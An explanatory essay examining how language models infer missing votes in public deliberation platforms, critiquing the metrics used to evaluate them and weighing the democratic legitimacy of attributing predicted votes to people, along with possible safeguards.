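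Whether a model can correct such an imbalance depends on why the votes are missing. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes three standard cases. Votes are *missing completely at random* if every vote is equally likely to be missing, which is the assumption behind the hit ratio. They are *missing at random* if the gaps depend on something recorded, such as whether a resident owns a home, and a model that uses this information can correct for them. They are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing vote itself, as when opponents stay silent. Standard methods can then be biased, and the bias can't be detected from the recorded votes.

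The width of the interval also depends on the number of votes. Propositions in the consultation on freedom of assembly averaged six votes, and an evenly split proposition with six votes has an interval from 19% to 81%. In eurhope the average was 204 votes, which narrows the interval to between 43% and 57%. An inferred rate of 60% would count as a hit in the small consultation and a miss in the large one, although the error could be the same in both. If the researchers recalculated the intervals for each number of votes per person, narrower intervals could also have hidden some of the improvement from extra votes.

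Even a perfect model would not always score 1.0. When a small random sample of participants votes on each proposition, about one interval in 20 fails to contain the real approval rate, so a perfect model would average about 0.95 and often score slightly less. In sparse consultations, a score just below 0.95 is therefore not necessarily a failure. The German tax debate is different because real votes fill 62% of its matrix. If those votes were a fair sample, the intervals should almost always contain a perfect model's estimates.

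But a useless model could get a perfect hit ratio. Polis fills each missing vote with the average vote on that proposition, which leaves every approval rate unchanged and treats everyone who didn't vote on a proposition as if they had the same opinion. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (2023) warns that filling gaps with a constant changes the character of a dataset and can bias results, especially when there are many questions. A hit ratio is therefore informative only alongside measures of individual votes and groups.

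Consensus distortion has a different weakness, because it takes the largest of several errors, each of which may come from very few votes. In the Remesh consultations on freedom of assembly and campus protests, the held-out 15% averages less than one vote per proposition. Lequeu and colleagues include only eligible propositions, but many groups probably still have few held-out votes on each.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are equally likely in both directions. With three groups and ten held-out votes from each, the largest group error would average about 19 points, even if the groups' approval rates were nearly right in the full matrix. With 100 votes from each group, it would average about six points. The benchmark's 21.7 points may therefore overstate how badly the best model misrepresents whole groups, but we can't tell by how much from the average alone.

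Low community stability could also mean that the original groups were unreliable. Ten votes are too few to tell us much about someone's position on 1,000 proposals, so the groups may partly reflect which proposals people happened to see. To check this, one could split the real votes randomly in half and group people separately by each half. If those two groupings differ as much as the groupings before and after inference, the low scores don't show that inference broke up real communities.

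### Votes that nobody cast

Lequeu and colleagues also raise the objection that inference attributes to people views they never expressed. They cite Revel and Pénigaud, whose argument doesn't depend on how often the predictions are wrong, so better measures can't settle the objection.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no single collective will for a model to discover. Different fair ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners, and people's answers depend on the options and the setting, including whether they vote in secret. Polls, elections and inferred votes all give partial pictures. They are useful when people can question them, but dangerous when a government treats one of them as the will of the people, because it could then dismiss its opponents by claiming to know what they really want.

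Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise* illustrates a danger of inferring a population's preferences from few queries. In the story, a computer briefly interviews one voter and then decides who will govern. This election would be extraordinarily efficient by the ratio NK/n, but citizens would have lost something even if the computer chose exactly the government that a full vote would have chosen.

According to Revel and Pénigaud, that loss includes people's control over how their preferences count. In an ordinary vote, each person fills in a ballot and everyone can understand how the ballots produce a result. When a language model turns people's words into predicted preferences, they can't easily check that it gave everyone equal weight, and no one can hold the model responsible for a wrong prediction. Revel and Pénigaud therefore think AI-generated accounts of public opinion should influence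 decisions without binding anyone.

They also distinguish between inferring preferences and helping people form them. A model might correctly predict that a resident would click "disagree" on a congestion charge today, but the resident might support the charge after hearing how the city would spend the money. Treating the prediction as a vote would skip the discussion that could have changed the resident's mind.

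This objection seems stronger for predicted votes than for approval rates. A random sample of 385 residents also supports conclusions about people who weren't asked, but it doesn't assign an opinion to any one of them. An agent that only needs to know how popular a proposal is can likewise report an estimate with a margin of error. It needs predictions about individuals to find out which people agree with one another or to choose a list that represents them. In those cases, a person might reasonably ask why a vote they never cast appears under their name.

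### Possible safeguards

One response is to use inferred votes only to find proposals for a later vote, as Konya and colleagues did with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Nobody has to accept a predicted vote as their own, but the model still influences which proposals people can vote on. It can also influence the discussion. Remesh shows participants what share of the group agrees with their answer, and it calculates that share partly from predicted votes. A wrong prediction could therefore discourage someone from developing an idea before the final vote.

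The city could check for good proposals that the model rejected. Suppose it puts 50 of its 1,000 proposals on a short list, then draws 30 of the other 950 at random and asks everyone to vote on those too, which takes each resident five minutes. If none of the 30 reaches 60% approval, the city can be about 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of the rejected proposals would have. But the model could still have missed almost 95 such proposals, and one that matters greatly to a small group might be among them.

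Showing uncertainty would make it harder to mistake predictions for real votes. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* describes *multiple imputation* as the standard method for missing data. The software fills in the gaps several times, drawing different plausible votes each time, and the results show how much the conclusions vary. If five completed matrices give a proposal approval rates of 53%, 58%, 61%, 63% and 70%, the average is 61%. With m matrices and a variance of B between their results, the standard error is

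$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)B},$$

which is about seven points here. A reader would then know that the proposal might well lack majority support.

But the accuracy of the calculation depends on the model that draws the votes. If opponents are less likely to vote and the model doesn't allow for this, all five matrices will overestimate support, and the margin of error won't reflect the bias. Even with an accurate margin, the city must still decide what to do with a proposal that might have 50% or 70% support. If it cautiously excluded uncertain proposals, it would tend to exclude those from small groups, for which the model has the least data.

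Residents could also correct their own predicted votes, which would give them some control and give the model new evidence. But a resident who cast ten votes in the town meeting has 990 predicted ones, and checking them all would take 2.75 hours, nearly as long as voting on everything. If 75% of the predictions are right, about 248 are wrong, and a resident who checks 20 at random will find about five of those errors. The city could ask first about the votes most likely to change the short list, but many other errors would remain.

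People may also accept predictions they should reject. Revel and Pénigaud warn that people tend to rely too much on AI systems and can give in to their suggestions. The city could avoid this by asking for a resident's opinion before showing the prediction, but it would then be collecting another vote. It also couldn't treat silence as approval, since some residents would never look at their predicted votes. Residents with more time and confidence would make more corrections, so the matrix would represent them more accurately than everyone else.

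A direct vote on the final proposals answers the objection most clearly, because people's own votes then decide the result. Like the peacebuilders, the participants in the project on policies for AI assistants voted directly on the final text, so errors in the inferred votes could not inflate the final approval rates.

The vote can't show whether a better proposal failed to reach the ballot, and it records only the opinions of those who take part. It also works best for infrequent decisions, since an AI system that acts many times a minute can't hold a vote before each action.
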